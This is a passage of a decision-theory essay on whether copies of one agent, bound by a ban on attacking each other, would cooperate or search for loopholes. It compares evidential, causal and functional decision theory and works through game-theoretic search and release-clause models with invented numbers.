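The result shows how little Hofstadter could assume about twenty clever friends, though it doesn't refute his argument, which is about people who accept it. The chance that two of the friends, picked at random, chose alike is only about 56%, well short of the 71% that an evidential decision theorist would need. Copies are in a better position because they are alike by virtue of how they were made, whereas Hofstadter had to hope that everybody was equally rational.

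Likeness alone isn't enough to make copies cooperate without a binding. Two copies of Nagel would certainly choose alike, and both would defect. Copies could do without a binding if they always chose alike and each reasoned from that fact.

### What functional decision theory adds

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, with the same payoffs as Lewis's. A functional decision theorist cooperates because the twin runs the same decision procedure and so must make the same choice. An evidential decision theorist also cooperates, so the twin case doesn't distinguish the two theories, although they differ over which similarities matter.

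Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. They may also both be pink, but if one had been green, the other would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the answers "subjunctively depend" on the same function, while the colours merely match. A functional decision theorist takes account of subjunctive dependence and ignores mere matches. Levinstein and Soares apply this to twins in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). They argue that you control what your algorithm does, and since your twin's algorithm is the same, you control what it does too. Schwarz lists cooperation with a twin among the theory's "insane" recommendations.

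Functional decision theory is vague about what counts as running the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that working out which things depend on an agent's procedure may be the largest open problem for their theory. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* focuses on a related gap, which is that the theory doesn't explain how to reason about a fixed procedure giving a different answer than it actually does.

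In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a functional decision theorist has no objective way to tell whether another agent is running their procedure, because there is no fact to discover. He imagines a foreign calculator that gives the same answers as ours, except that it adds a minus sign when ours has none and omits it when ours has one. It might be computing the negative of each sum, or the minus sign might mean "positive" in that country, in which case it computes exactly what ours does. MacAskill thinks nothing about the physical machines determines which description is correct.

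This objection has little force for two exact copies in the same situation, because any one interpretation of their physical states gives the same procedure for both. It becomes more serious once the copies have changed. MacAskill also complains that a tiny physical difference can flip the theory's advice. A slowly drifting copy is a good example, because at some point a functional decision theorist has to stop treating it as another instance of their own procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the link between two agents to weaken gradually, which would make the change less abrupt, but they don't say how to measure the strength of the link.

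### What breaks the likeness

Copies can differ in what they know. Suppose copy A discovers a flaw in the ban on attack and copy B doesn't. A can't assume that B will do whatever A does, because B doesn't face the choice of whether to use the flaw. A can conclude at most that B would have made the same choice after the same discovery. How likely B is to make that discovery is a separate question, and it depends on how similarly the two copies search for flaws.

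Later experience also makes copies diverge. As a rough model, suppose two copies would give the same answer, except that events in each copy's life independently reverse its answer with probability e. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the copies choose alike with probability (1 − e)² + e². With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, evidential cooperation requires this probability to be above 5/7, which holds as long as e is below about 17%. Cooperation can therefore survive a fair amount of divergence, but copies that live apart for decades could easily exceed that limit.

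A difference in roles can break the link between the copies' choices. Suppose A is armed and B isn't, so only A can attack. A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace, and its choice provides no evidence about B, which has no choice to make. Hofstadter's argument doesn't apply either, because it requires a symmetric game. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the argument to asymmetric games by repeatedly ruling out any outcome that gives a player less than that player could guarantee alone. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, this leaves mutual peace. But A can guarantee itself 5 by attacking, so here the method rules out peace and leaves the attack.

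Copies may doubt that they are alike even when they are. Hofstadter illustrates this with a game he credits to Bob Wolf. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back looks like the obvious choice until a player wonders whether somebody else might waver. The others are probably wondering the same thing, and realising this makes the player think wavering is more likely. The doubt grows until pushing seems the only safe choice. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt, and he thinks clever players are more prone to it.

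He makes the slide sound more inevitable than it is. If each of the other nineteen has an independent 1% chance of pushing, holding back is still worth about $826 on average. Pushing becomes better only when that chance exceeds about 11%. A small doubt therefore need not grow, provided the players can see that it is small. Copies have some advantage here, since each can treat its own inclination to push as a guide to the others'. But a copy that is seriously tempted to push then has reason to fear that the others are too.

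### Goals that point to oneself

Two copies can have identically worded goals and still want different things. If copies A and B each have the goal "that I survive", A wants A to survive and B wants B to survive. Philosophers call such goals indexical, because what they refer to depends on who has them. If both copies have the goal "that the library survives", they want the same thing.

The prisoner's dilemma arises only if each copy cares more about its own payoff than about the other's. Suppose instead that each copy values every outcome at the sum of both copies' payoffs in the original table.

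| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

Keeping the peace is now better for A whatever B does, since 6 is more than 5 and 5 is more than 2. Even a causal decision theorist keeps the peace, without having to know how alike the copies are. They don't need to be perfectly unselfish. If each copy counts the other's payoff at two thirds of its own or more, attacking never pays. (A shared goal doesn't guarantee agreement about how to reach it, and a copy with different information may attack because it thinks the other is about to burn down the library by mistake.)

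At the other extreme, suppose there is one prize that the copies can't divide or share, and each wants it for itself. It is worth 1 to the copy that gets it and 0 to the other. If A's chance of getting it is w, B's is 1 − w, so any change that helps A hurts B by the same amount. The copies are in complete conflict even though they have the same memories, the same procedure and the same sentence expressing their goal. Their likeness makes things worse, because each will think of every trick that the other thinks of.

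Rival copies again share an interest if fighting harms them both. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to each copy, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting lowers each copy's payoff by 0.2. A fight is then worth 0.3 to each copy beforehand, while a fair coin toss for the prize is worth 0.5. Both prefer the toss, but the loser would then rather fight for an expected 0.3 than accept 0, so the toss works only if both are bound in advance to accept the result.

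Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma is a similar problem. A trillionaire offers a billion dollars to one of twenty leading thinkers if exactly one of them sends in their name by telegram. The players can't communicate, and the winner may not share the money. If they all reason alike, either everyone sends a telegram or nobody does, and no one wins. Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only on one particular number. Exactly one telegram then arrives about 38% of the time, which gives each player a chance of just under 2%. A player who rolls any other number will be tempted to send one anyway, so for those with weak wills Hofstadter imagines a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result.

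With only two players, each would send a telegram with probability one half. Half the time, one of them would win, so each would have a one in four chance. If the players are copies, their original can do better by tossing a coin in advance to decide whether the copy that wakes in the left-hand room or the one in the right-hand room will send the telegram. One copy then always wins, and each has a one in two chance. This works only if the copies can tell which room they are in.

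### Binding before the copies exist

The original can settle the question of attack in advance too. Suppose it knows that one copy will end up armed and the other won't, but has no idea which of them it will be. Its reasoning is as follows:

1. I am equally likely to become either copy. **(Disputed: the original may know more than this.)**
2. Without a rule, the armed copy will attack. One copy will get 5 and the other 0, so my prospects are worth 2.5.
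3. With a working rule that forbids both copies to attack, each will get 3.
4. Therefore I am better off with the rule.

John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, when he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Rawls's readers have to imagine this ignorance, but an agent about to be copied may really not know which copy it will be. Some philosophers would say there is no answer to know, because the original has an equal claim to be both. But the calculation comes out the same if the original cares equally about both copies, since their payoffs average 2.5 without the rule and 3 with it.

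The disputed premise matters more. If the original gives itself a chance s of being the armed copy, having no rule is worth 5s, and it prefers the rule only when s is below 60%. Voldemort knew he would remain an adult wizard while his copy was an infant. Had he thought only about the next few years, he would have preferred a curse that bound only the infant. A curse on both makes sense for someone who plans to live forever, since the infant will grow up to be as capable as he is, and he can't tell which of them will have the advantage centuries later.

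Some agents would follow the rule without a curse. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of functional decision theory in which an agent chooses a policy that specifies an act for each thing it might observe. Before the copying, "attack if armed" is worth 2.5 and "keep the peace if armed" is worth 3, so an agent that judged its policies from that standpoint would keep the peace even after finding itself with the weapon. An evidential decision theorist who found the weapon would use it.

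A release clause is also harder to justify from the original's standpoint before copying. If one copy gets around the ban while the other remains helpless, the attacker gets 5 and the victim gets 0, an average of 2.5. If a clause lets the victim fight back, both get 1. A copy that expects to obey the ban wants the clause, because 1 is better than 0. But the original could become either the attacker or the victim, so on average an attack is worse for it with the clause than without. With these payoffs, the original should want the clause only if it makes attacks much rarer.

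Binding after the copies have diverged is harder. The armed copy now knows that it is armed and will accept a ban only if it is compensated. A ban would lower its payoff from 5 to 3 and raise the unarmed copy's from 0 to 3, so both could gain if the unarmed copy gave it between 2 and 3 in return. The armed copy would end up with at least 5 and the unarmed copy with at most 1, whereas a rule made before copying would have given them 3 each. Even this deal requires the unarmed copy to have something to give, and the armed copy to hold off while they negotiate.

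If neither copy is sure which is stronger, they may not reach a deal. Each knows about its own secret preparations but not the other's, so both may think they have a better than 60% chance of being stronger and refuse the ban. The original had no secrets from itself and could bind both copies with a single decision. But because it acted early, it had to write the rule without knowing what the copies would later learn.

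### The causal decision theorist that rewrites itself

An agent can also bind its copies by changing the procedure they will inherit. A causal decision theorist will do this if it expects to meet them in a prisoner's dilemma, but the new procedure treats some copies very differently from others.

Suppose that it makes a copy on Friday and stores it. It rewrites itself on Monday and makes another copy on Tuesday. It expects to meet both later, in situations where neither side can see what the other has decided. On Monday it reasons:

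1. I should choose a new procedure according to what adopting it will cause.
2. Tuesday's copy will inherit the procedure I adopt today. If the procedure is to keep the peace with that copy, both of us will keep the peace and I'll get 3. If it is to attack, both of us will attack and I'll get 1.
3. Friday's copy already exists, and nothing I do to myself today will affect what it does. Whatever it does, I'll get more by attacking it.
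4. Therefore I should adopt a procedure that keeps the peace with Tuesday's copy and attacks Friday's.

*Son of CDT* (causal decision theory), an entry on the reference site Arbital, describes the rewritten agent in similar terms. The moment of the agent's creation has a "magical significance" for it, and any agents it builds will give that same moment the same significance.

When Friday's copy wakes up, it can reason the same way and rewrite itself too. The two agents then have the same procedure except for the date of the rewrite, but they still attack each other because neither rewrite caused the other. Each can go on to make copies that don't attack one another, which could lead to two families that have the same rules but fight each other permanently.

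The date matters only because it usually indicates what the agent can still influence. If Friday's copy were going to read the agent's new code before choosing, the rewrite would affect the copy's choice, and the agent would have a causal reason to include an offer to cooperate. A copy too far away to learn of the rewrite gets no such offer, even if it chooses years later.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe the same limitation in a case they call retro blackmail. A blackmailer has read an agent's original code and uses it to predict whether the agent will pay. The agent could now commit to refusing all such demands. A causal decision theorist declines, because committing now can't change the code the blackmailer already has. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that endorses the following reasoning. Anyone predicting the agent from its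 original code has to predict whether it will make the commitment, and will predict this correctly. If the agent commits, the blackmailer will have foreseen it and won't make the demand. They conclude that causal decision theorists who can rewrite themselves won't arrive at a satisfactory decision procedure, and that evidential decision theory is unstable for similar reasons.

### Is the asymmetry a flaw?

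The argument for calling it a flaw is that once Friday's copy has rewritten itself, the two agents are as alike as any two copies, and both may know it. Yet they get 1 each when they could have had 3. The only difference between them and copies that cooperate is the date the copy was made.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the limits of one's influence are not arbitrary. Schelling's house buyer gains nothing from his bet if the seller has already made a similar one, and nobody thinks his reasoning is therefore defective. MacAskill's critique includes a case that makes ignoring an older copy look sensible. You must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right-hand box is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb on the left because the simulation chose the right-hand box. She is wrong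 only once in a trillion trillion predictions. A functional decision theorist takes the left-hand box, because an agent that does so will almost never find a bomb in it. A causal decision theorist pays the $100 and lives, even if it has rewritten itself since the simulation.

This helps the causal decision theorist less than it appears to. In MacAskill's case the agent can see the bomb, so it already knows what the old simulation did. When the agent meets Friday's copy, it doesn't yet know the copy's choice, and the best available evidence is how alike they are. So someone could take the right-hand box and still think it foolish to fight an identical copy.

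Another objection comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, whose argument Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. Causal decision theorists often appeal to the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it will leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, which causal decision theory appears to violate. But from Monday onwards, the rewriting agent doesn't violate it in dealing with Friday's copy, because no sequence of acts open to the agent would make that copy peaceful. The agent's mistake was to copy itself on Friday, before the rewrite on Monday. If it had rewritten itself first, both would have had the peaceful procedure and got 3. A causal decision theorist who foresaw the meeting would have done so.

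So the asymmetry is defensible as advice to an agent that is stuck with an older copy, but it is a serious defect in a procedure meant to prevent conflict among all copies. The test of reflective consistency doesn't detect this defect. The rewritten agent can pass the test and still fight Friday's copy, because it has no reason to rewrite itself again. A second rewrite would have no more effect on that copy than the first.

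Rewriting its decision procedure solves the problem only if the agent does so before the first copy is made. This doesn't help an agent that already has an old copy in storage, or one that wakes up to find that it is one of two. A ban enforced from outside, like Voldemort's curse, can also cover older copies, because it restricts what they can do whatever procedure they run. A causal decision theorist would accept such a ban even after the copies had been made, because the ban would cause Friday's copy to keep the peace.

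## How an unconditional rule rewards the search for a loophole

A ban imposed from outside restrains the copies only until one of them finds a way around it. Whether they look for one depends on what they would gain by finding it.

### Kinds of loophole

Enforcement can fail. Suppose a device enforces a ban on attacks by freezing any copy that starts one, but takes a second to restart after a power cut. A copy that can cause a power cut can attack during that second without being frozen. Its victim could do the same, but doesn't know when the power cut will come and so can't take advantage of it.

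The wording of a rule can leave out a harmful act. A rule against killing doesn't stop a copy from locking another in a cell for ever. In the *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread*, a reader who wondered why Voldemort hadn't got rid of Harry suggested freezing him, wiping his memory or shooting him into space. A ban on ending another copy's life arguably covers none of these. Jehiel and Newman (2009), in *Loopholes*, give a real case in which California passed a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, and riders complied by strapping the helmets to their arms. The state then rewrote the law to require the helmet to be on the rider's head.

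A copy can also attack through a third party, for example by paying an outsider. Astazha thought the curse covered this too, and noted that Voldemort had given his armed followers only non-lethal instructions.

Finally, a copy can change until it no longer counts as a copy under the rule. If the rule binds anyone who has the original's memories, a copy could erase enough of those memories to escape it. This can backfire, because a rule that forbids copies to attack each other protects only copies, so the altered one loses its protection too. It benefits only if the rule uses different tests for attackers and victims, or if the others don't notice the change.

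A copy that finds a loophole can keep some kinds secret for longer than others. Anyone can read the wording of a rule, and once one copy has used a gap in it the rest will know about it, whereas a trick with the power supply might stay secret for years. But even a short lead is enough if the first attack is decisive.

### A model of the search

The following model is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented and it doesn't come from a published source.

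Copies A and B are bound by an unconditional ban on attack. Each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to search for a loophole. Searching reduces a copy's payoff by c = 1 and succeeds with probability p = 0.2. For now, we assume the two searches are independent. A copy that finds the loophole alone attacks and gains G = 10, while its victim, who is still bound, loses L = 20. If both find it, they fight and each loses D = 8. If neither finds it, neither attacks.

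Let q be the probability that the other copy finds the loophole. If the other copy fails, success is worth G. If the other copy succeeds, success is worth L − D, because losing 8 in a fight is better than losing 20 as a helpless victim. Searching therefore pays when

p[(1 − q)G + q(L − D)] > c

If B doesn't search, q is 0 and the left-hand side is 0.2 × 10, or 2. If B searches, q is 0.2 and the left-hand side is 0.2 × (8 + 2.4), or 2.08. Both are more than 1, so A should search whatever B does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, and searching is dominant for B too.

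When both search, each has a 16% chance of being the only finder, a 16% chance of being the victim and a 4% chance of ending up in a fight. On average each gets 0.16 × 10 − 0.16 × 20 − 0.04 × 8 − 1, which is −2.92. The full set of average payoffs, with A's first, is:

| | B does not search | B searches |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not search** | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| **A searches** | 1, −4 | −2.92, −2.92 |

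The ban was supposed to free the copies from a prisoner's dilemma about attacking, but it has left them in another one about searching for loopholes. They could add a ban on searching, but that ban might have loopholes too, and it is hard to stop a copy from thinking.

lfghjkl's complaint was that the search would waste Voldemort's time. In this example the search accounts for only 1 of the 2.92 that each copy loses, and the attacks that follow account for the other 1.92.

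Searching is not worthwhile if its chance of success is below about 10%, or if the search itself lowers the copy's payoff by more than about 2.1. The model also assumes that every copy that finds a loophole attacks, and that each copy treats the other's decision as fixed. An evidential decision theorist would not search if the chance that both copies make the same decision about searching were above about 63%.

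### Searching for gain and searching for safety

A copy might search for a loophole because it wants to attack or because it fears being attacked. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines how these motives interact between states. The security dilemma is that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.

Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, it would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memo favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which is the top left cell of the table above.

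Jervis contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would like that best. But if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts the rest will go after a rabbit too. Only fear leads the hunters to give up on the stag, whereas each player in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by exploiting the others.

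The search model can separate the hope of gain from the fear of being attacked. Suppose a copy would gain nothing by attacking (G = 0) but isn't sure the other copy is equally harmless. With p = 0.2, searching for safety alone is worthwhile only if the other copy has more than a 42% chance of finding the loophole. In the original example that chance is at most 20%, so the copy must be searching in hope of gain. If each search succeeded half the time, fear could be reason enough. A harmless copy would then search if it expected the other to, and otherwise refrain, as in the stag hunt.

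According to Jervis, the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over offence, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The copies don't meet the second condition, because looking for a loophole to fight back involves the same work as looking for one to attack. A copy that catches another searching can't tell which the other intends.

Jervis also thinks fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait and see what others do. Lowering L would give the copies less to fear, but the attacker's gain would also have to fall to stop the search. If L fell from 20 to 8, being attacked would be no worse than fighting, yet a search would still be worth 1.6 against a copy that was also searching, which is more than the search costs.

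Unlike the copies, states have no authority above them to enforce a ban. Jervis says that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each state would give up the power to exploit others if the others were similarly restrained, but would otherwise want to keep it. An enforced ban at first assures the copies that the others are restrained, but they lose that assurance once they suspect a loophole.

### Twenty copies

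A group of copies is more likely to find a loophole than any one member. Suppose twenty copies search independently and each has a 5% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. The chance that exactly one succeeds is about 38%, and that copy would be free to attack the nineteen others, which would still be bound.

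The incentive to search also grows with the number of potential victims. Against a single rival, a 5% chance of gaining 10 is worth 0.5, which is less than the search cost of 1. But if a lone finder can attack all nineteen others and gain 10 from each, the prize is 190, and a 5% chance of it is worth 9.5 when nobody else is searching. If everybody is searching, a given copy has only about a 1.9% chance of being the sole finder, but that is still worth about 3.6. Twenty copies can therefore have reason to search for a loophole even when two would not.

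### When copies find the same flaw

So far we have assumed that the searches are independent, which is unrealistic for exact copies. If two copies have the same abilities and information and search in the same way, they will succeed or fail together.

| When both copies search | Independent searches | Identical searches |
|---|---|---|
| **Only A finds the loophole** | 16% | 0% |
| **Only B finds it** | 16% | 0% |
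| **Both find it** | 4% | 20% |
| **Neither finds it** | 64% | 80% |
| **Average payoff to each** | −2.92 | −2.60 |

If the searches are identical, neither copy ever finds the loophole alone, but the copies are only slightly better off, because a fifth of the time they both find it and fight. A causal decision theorist still searches, because if B is searching and A isn't, A has a 20% chance of losing 20 and gets −4 on average, which is worse than the −2.60 A gets if both search. An evidential or functional decision theorist who knows that both copies will decide alike compares −2.60 if both search with 0 if neither does, and doesn't search.

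If twenty exact copies search identically, the chance that anyone finds the loophole falls from 64% to 5%, though if one finds it, they all do. If the twenty are split into five groups of four, with identical searches within each group and independent searches between groups, the chance is about 23%. Real copies would probably fall between the extremes. The lone finder's advantage depends on how far the copies have diverged, for instance because they have different information.

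Copies can also make their searches differ on purpose. A copy that hopes to be the only one to find a loophole could toss coins to decide where to look. Another copy may well have the same idea, but its coins will land differently, so the searches become more independent.

Two sides with equal abilities can therefore get different results. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between an attacker and a defender who may both use the same AI model to look for software flaws. The attacker only needs a working exploit, whereas the defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, release it and wait for people to install it. A better AI model helps the defender if the defender gets it first, because the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities. If both sides get it at the same time, it doesn't help the defender and can leave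 the defender worse off.

Landolt and colleagues treat each attempt as an independent chance event, even when both sides use the same AI model. Their result therefore applies to equally skilled rivals whose attempts succeed or fail independently, not to exact copies that find the same flaw at the same moment. Their defender also cannot strike back.

### When the finder can have the flaw repaired

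The copies in the search model can't repair the ban, but someone who finds a flaw in software can report it to the manufacturer. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models two rival states that use the same software and must decide whether to report the flaws they find or hoard them. A report closes the flaw for both states. If only one state holds a flaw, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If both hold it, these effects cancel out. An open flaw also imposes a social cost of between 0 and 1 on each state, because criminals can use it.

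Both states reporting is a stable outcome only if the social cost is at its maximum of 1. A state that knows its rival reports everything can infer that it was the first to find any flaw that is still open, so it can hoard the flaw safely. Two evenly matched states both hoard if the social cost is below one third. Above that, one hoards and the other reports. When one state is much more skilled than the other, the weaker one is more likely to report. Copies start out evenly matched, so they don't get this benefit.

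Moore and colleagues also vary m, the chance that a second state will rediscover a flaw the first has found. Under their payoffs, two evenly matched states both hoard as long as the social cost is below (1 − m)/(1 + m). They thought the best evidence for ordinary software suggested that m was roughly 10%, which gives a limit of about 0.82. If m is 90%, the limit is only about 0.05, because keeping a flaw secret gives a state little advantage when its rival probably has it too.

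Likeness therefore discourages hoarding in their model but doesn't stop the search in the model of the two copies. A state that expects its rival to find a flaw can disarm both of them by reporting the flaw, but a copy under the curse has nobody to report to, so it can protect itself only by finding the loophole too.

Moore and colleagues make some convenient assumptions, including that manufacturers repair flaws immediately and that attacks always succeed, and they leave out retaliation. States in their games also come across flaws without having to search for them, so the results cover what a state will do with a flaw it has found, but not whether it would look for one.

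### A rule that works hides its own flaws

Jehiel and Newman offer one explanation for why a rule might still have a flaw long after it took effect. In their model, employers don't know whether their workers have a way to cheat. They can guard against cheating by adding a clause to the contract or paying higher wages, but both are expensive. Before writing a contract, each employer watches some earlier workers but can't see what those workers' contracts prohibited.

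A contract that prevents cheating also prevents anyone from seeing that cheating is possible. Suppose an employer thinks there is an even chance that workers have no way to cheat, and that if they do have one, half of current contracts would let them use it. After watching one honest worker, the employer should raise the probability that workers have no way to cheat to two in three. If protection is expensive enough, the employer now leaves it out. The next worker then cheats if they can, and anyone who sees it happen learns to put the protection back.

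In Jehiel and Newman's model, half of all contracts contain a loophole in equilibrium when cheating is possible and each employer observes one earlier worker. Observing more workers lowers the share, which is about one in six by their equation when each employer observes ten. Some employers still leave loopholes because others have successfully prevented cheating, so they may not see the danger.

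The copies face a similar problem, because even a century of peace wouldn't show them that the ban has no loophole. But Jehiel and Newman model employers and workers, not rivals racing each other. Their workers usually learn automatically whether they can cheat, although in one extension they discover the method only some of the time. The model helps explain why people leave loopholes in their rules, but it doesn't predict a race to find them.

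Experienced parties with a lot of money at stake leave loopholes too. In 2016 the clothing company J. Crew used one in a debt contract to put $250 million of collateral out of its lenders' reach. Badawi's *Loopholes in Complex Contracts* opens with this case, then simulates contracts that inherit terms from earlier ones according to how well those terms performed. In the simulations, loopholes appear as a by-product of this learning, as the parties gradually permit more activity.

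### Would a better rule be simpler?

Someone who agrees with all of this might still object to adding a release clause, since the clause may have loopholes of its own. It seems simpler for the author to fix the existing loophole by wording the ban more carefully or enforcing it better.

This objection succeeds if the author can make searching a bad bet, which doesn't require a perfect ban. With the numbers used here, it is enough to bring the chance of success below about 10% or to make a searcher give up slightly more than 2 instead of 1. But the ban must be a stronger deterrent when the possible gain is larger. If a lone finder could gain 10 from each of nineteen victims, and still gave up only 1 to search, the chance of success would have to be below about 0.5%.

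The objection is also strong if somebody outside the group can maintain the rule. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, before its public release, to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. But a maintainer has to repair flaws before others rediscover them, and very similar copies might rediscover them almost immediately. The curse has no neutral maintainer, because its author is one of the rivals.

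Keeping the details of the ban secret is unlikely to be a good substitute. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) concludes from a game-theoretic model that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting scrutiny. But scrutiny would be riskier for the copies than for most software companies if the only people able to inspect the ban were those who wanted to escape it.

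Better wording also has limits, because a longer list of forbidden acts can suggest that anything missing from it is allowed. Chung and Fortnow study this problem for a bill of rights in *Loopholes*. A legislator who suspects they haven't thought of every right may do best to list none, even if they could add a sentence saying the list is incomplete.

The author could avoid lists by forbidding any act that harms another copy, but this would also take away defences, because an unconditional ban restrains victims as well as attackers. A victim that might still be able to lock up its attacker under a ban on killing couldn't do so under a ban on all harm, and a copy that got around the wider ban would have more to gain. If better drafting halved p to 0.1 but doubled G to 20, searching against a copy that wasn't searching would still be worth 2, and the victim would probably lose more.

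## How a release clause removes the advantage

Suppose the author keeps the ban on attack unchanged and adds a release clause that lets a copy fight back if another copy attacks it. A copy that finds a loophole in the ban can still attack, but it can no longer count on its victim being forbidden to resist.

### Adding the clause to the search model

The search model's numbers are unchanged. A search lowers the searcher's payoff by 1 and succeeds with probability p = 0.2. A lone finder gains G = 10 by attacking, its victim loses L = 20, and each copy loses D = 8 in a fight. Under the unconditional rule, both copies search, and each gets −2.92 on average.

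With the clause, an attack frees the victim but may also disable it. Let r be the response probability, the chance that a victim released by an attack can still answer it. Assume for now that a victim that can answer always does, and that the two copies then fight and lose 8 each. The average results of an attack are:

- **Attacker:** (1 − r)G − rD = 10 − 18r
- **Victim:** −(1 − r)L − rD = −20 + 12r

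When r is 0, these are the same as under the unconditional rule. Each increase of 0.1 in r lowers the attacker's payoff by 1.8 and raises the victim's by 1.2, so the clause makes an attack worse for the two copies combined. Any benefit from the clause must therefore come mainly from preventing attacks.

### Three thresholds

If B isn't searching, a search by A is worth 0.2 × (10 − 18r). This falls to 1, the cost of the search, when r is 5/18, or about 0.28. When r is higher, a copy has no reason to search if the other does not.

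If B is searching, A also has to consider that B may succeed. If B does, a loophole is worth 12 − 12r to A, because it lets A lose 8 in a fight instead of 20 − 12r as a victim. B succeeds one time in five, so A's search is worth 0.2 × [0.8(10 − 18r) + 0.2(12 − 12r)], or 0.2 × (10.4 − 16.8r). This falls to 1 when r is about 0.32. Above that value, a copy has no reason to search, whatever the other does.

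A copy may already have a loophole, perhaps because it found one by accident. It doesn't need to search, so it attacks as long as 10 − 18r is positive, which is when r is below 10/18, or about 0.56.

| Response probability r | Attacker expects | Victim expects | Value of a search if the other copy isn't searching | Value of a search if the other copy is searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −20 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
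| 0.2 | 6.4 | −17.6 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | −16.4 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | −15.2 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | −12.8 | 0 | 0 |

(In the last row a loophole is worth nothing because no copy would use it.)

So a victim can stop the search without having a good chance of answering. With these numbers, one chance in three is enough because the search was already a gamble and the clause only has to make it slightly worse. An attack would still succeed two times out of three. Better enforcement also helps by lowering the first threshold, which is (G − c/p)/(G + D), where c is the cost of a search. Cutting p from 0.2 to 0.15 lowers the threshold from 0.28 to about 0.19.

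The third threshold has a counterpart in work on nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates the smallest prize that would justify a first strike as (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the other side, D is the damage from retaliation and I is an up-front cost. If π is 1 − r and I is 0, this is the condition for a copy that already holds a loophole.

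A release clause that is too weak does harm. At r = 0.2, both copies search and attack as often as they would without the clause, but more of the attacks turn into fights, so each copy gets about −3.11 instead of −2.92. On these numbers, an author who can't get r up to about 0.28 would do better to leave the clause out.

### Between the first two thresholds

If r is between 0.28 and 0.32, what each copy should do depends on what it expects of the other. At r = 0.3, the average payoffs are:

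| | B does not search | B searches |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not search** | 0, 0 | −3.28, −0.08 |
| **A searches** | −0.08, −3.28 | −3.21, −3.21 |

A does slightly better by matching B's choice. If B doesn't search, A gets 0 by not searching and −0.08 by searching. If B does search, A gets −3.28 by not searching and −3.21 by searching. So there are two equilibria in which each copy makes a definite choice: neither searches, or both do. With the clause, the hope of gain is no longer a sufficient reason to search, but the fear of being attacked remains, so the copies are now in a stag hunt. A copy should search only if it thinks there is more than about a 53% chance that the other is searching.

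Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) illustrates the same kind of fear with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, study when fear has this effect, using a model of two players disputing a territory. Depending on the version of the model, one player's aggression makes aggression either more attractive to the other, as in the stag hunt, or less attractive, as in the game of chicken, where each driver wants to hold course only if the other will swerve. They find that a larger first-mover advantage makes conflict more likely. A release clause directly reduces that advantage, so a copy gains less by attacking before the other can.

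Evidential decision theorists who know they will choose alike have an easy decision here, since 0 is better than −3.21. For causal decision theorists, similarity between copies can make the problem worse. The figures above assume independent searches. If the searches are identical, each copy still loses 2.6 on average when both search, while a copy that holds back when the other searches loses 4 − 2.4r. The bad equilibrium remains when r is below about 0.56, so there are two equilibria for r between 0.28 and 0.56, rather than only up to 0.32.

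### A clause that nobody invokes

The clause can prevent losses even if it is never triggered, contrary to Astazha's objection that it is useless if the rule works. Suppose r is 0.4. Neither copy searches for a loophole, so no attack found by searching ever triggers the clause. Deleting the clause would make both copies start searching and lower each one's payoff from 0 to −2.92.

In game theory, an event is off the equilibrium path if it never happens when everyone follows their equilibrium strategy. At r = 0.4, the attack that would trigger the clause is off the path because of what would happen if it occurred. Both copies consider what a loophole would be worth, which depends on whether a victim could respond. In Schelling's discussion of threats, the more certain it is that someone will carry out a threat, the less likely they are to have to. The lack of any record of use is therefore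 poor evidence against such a clause.

### Mistakes

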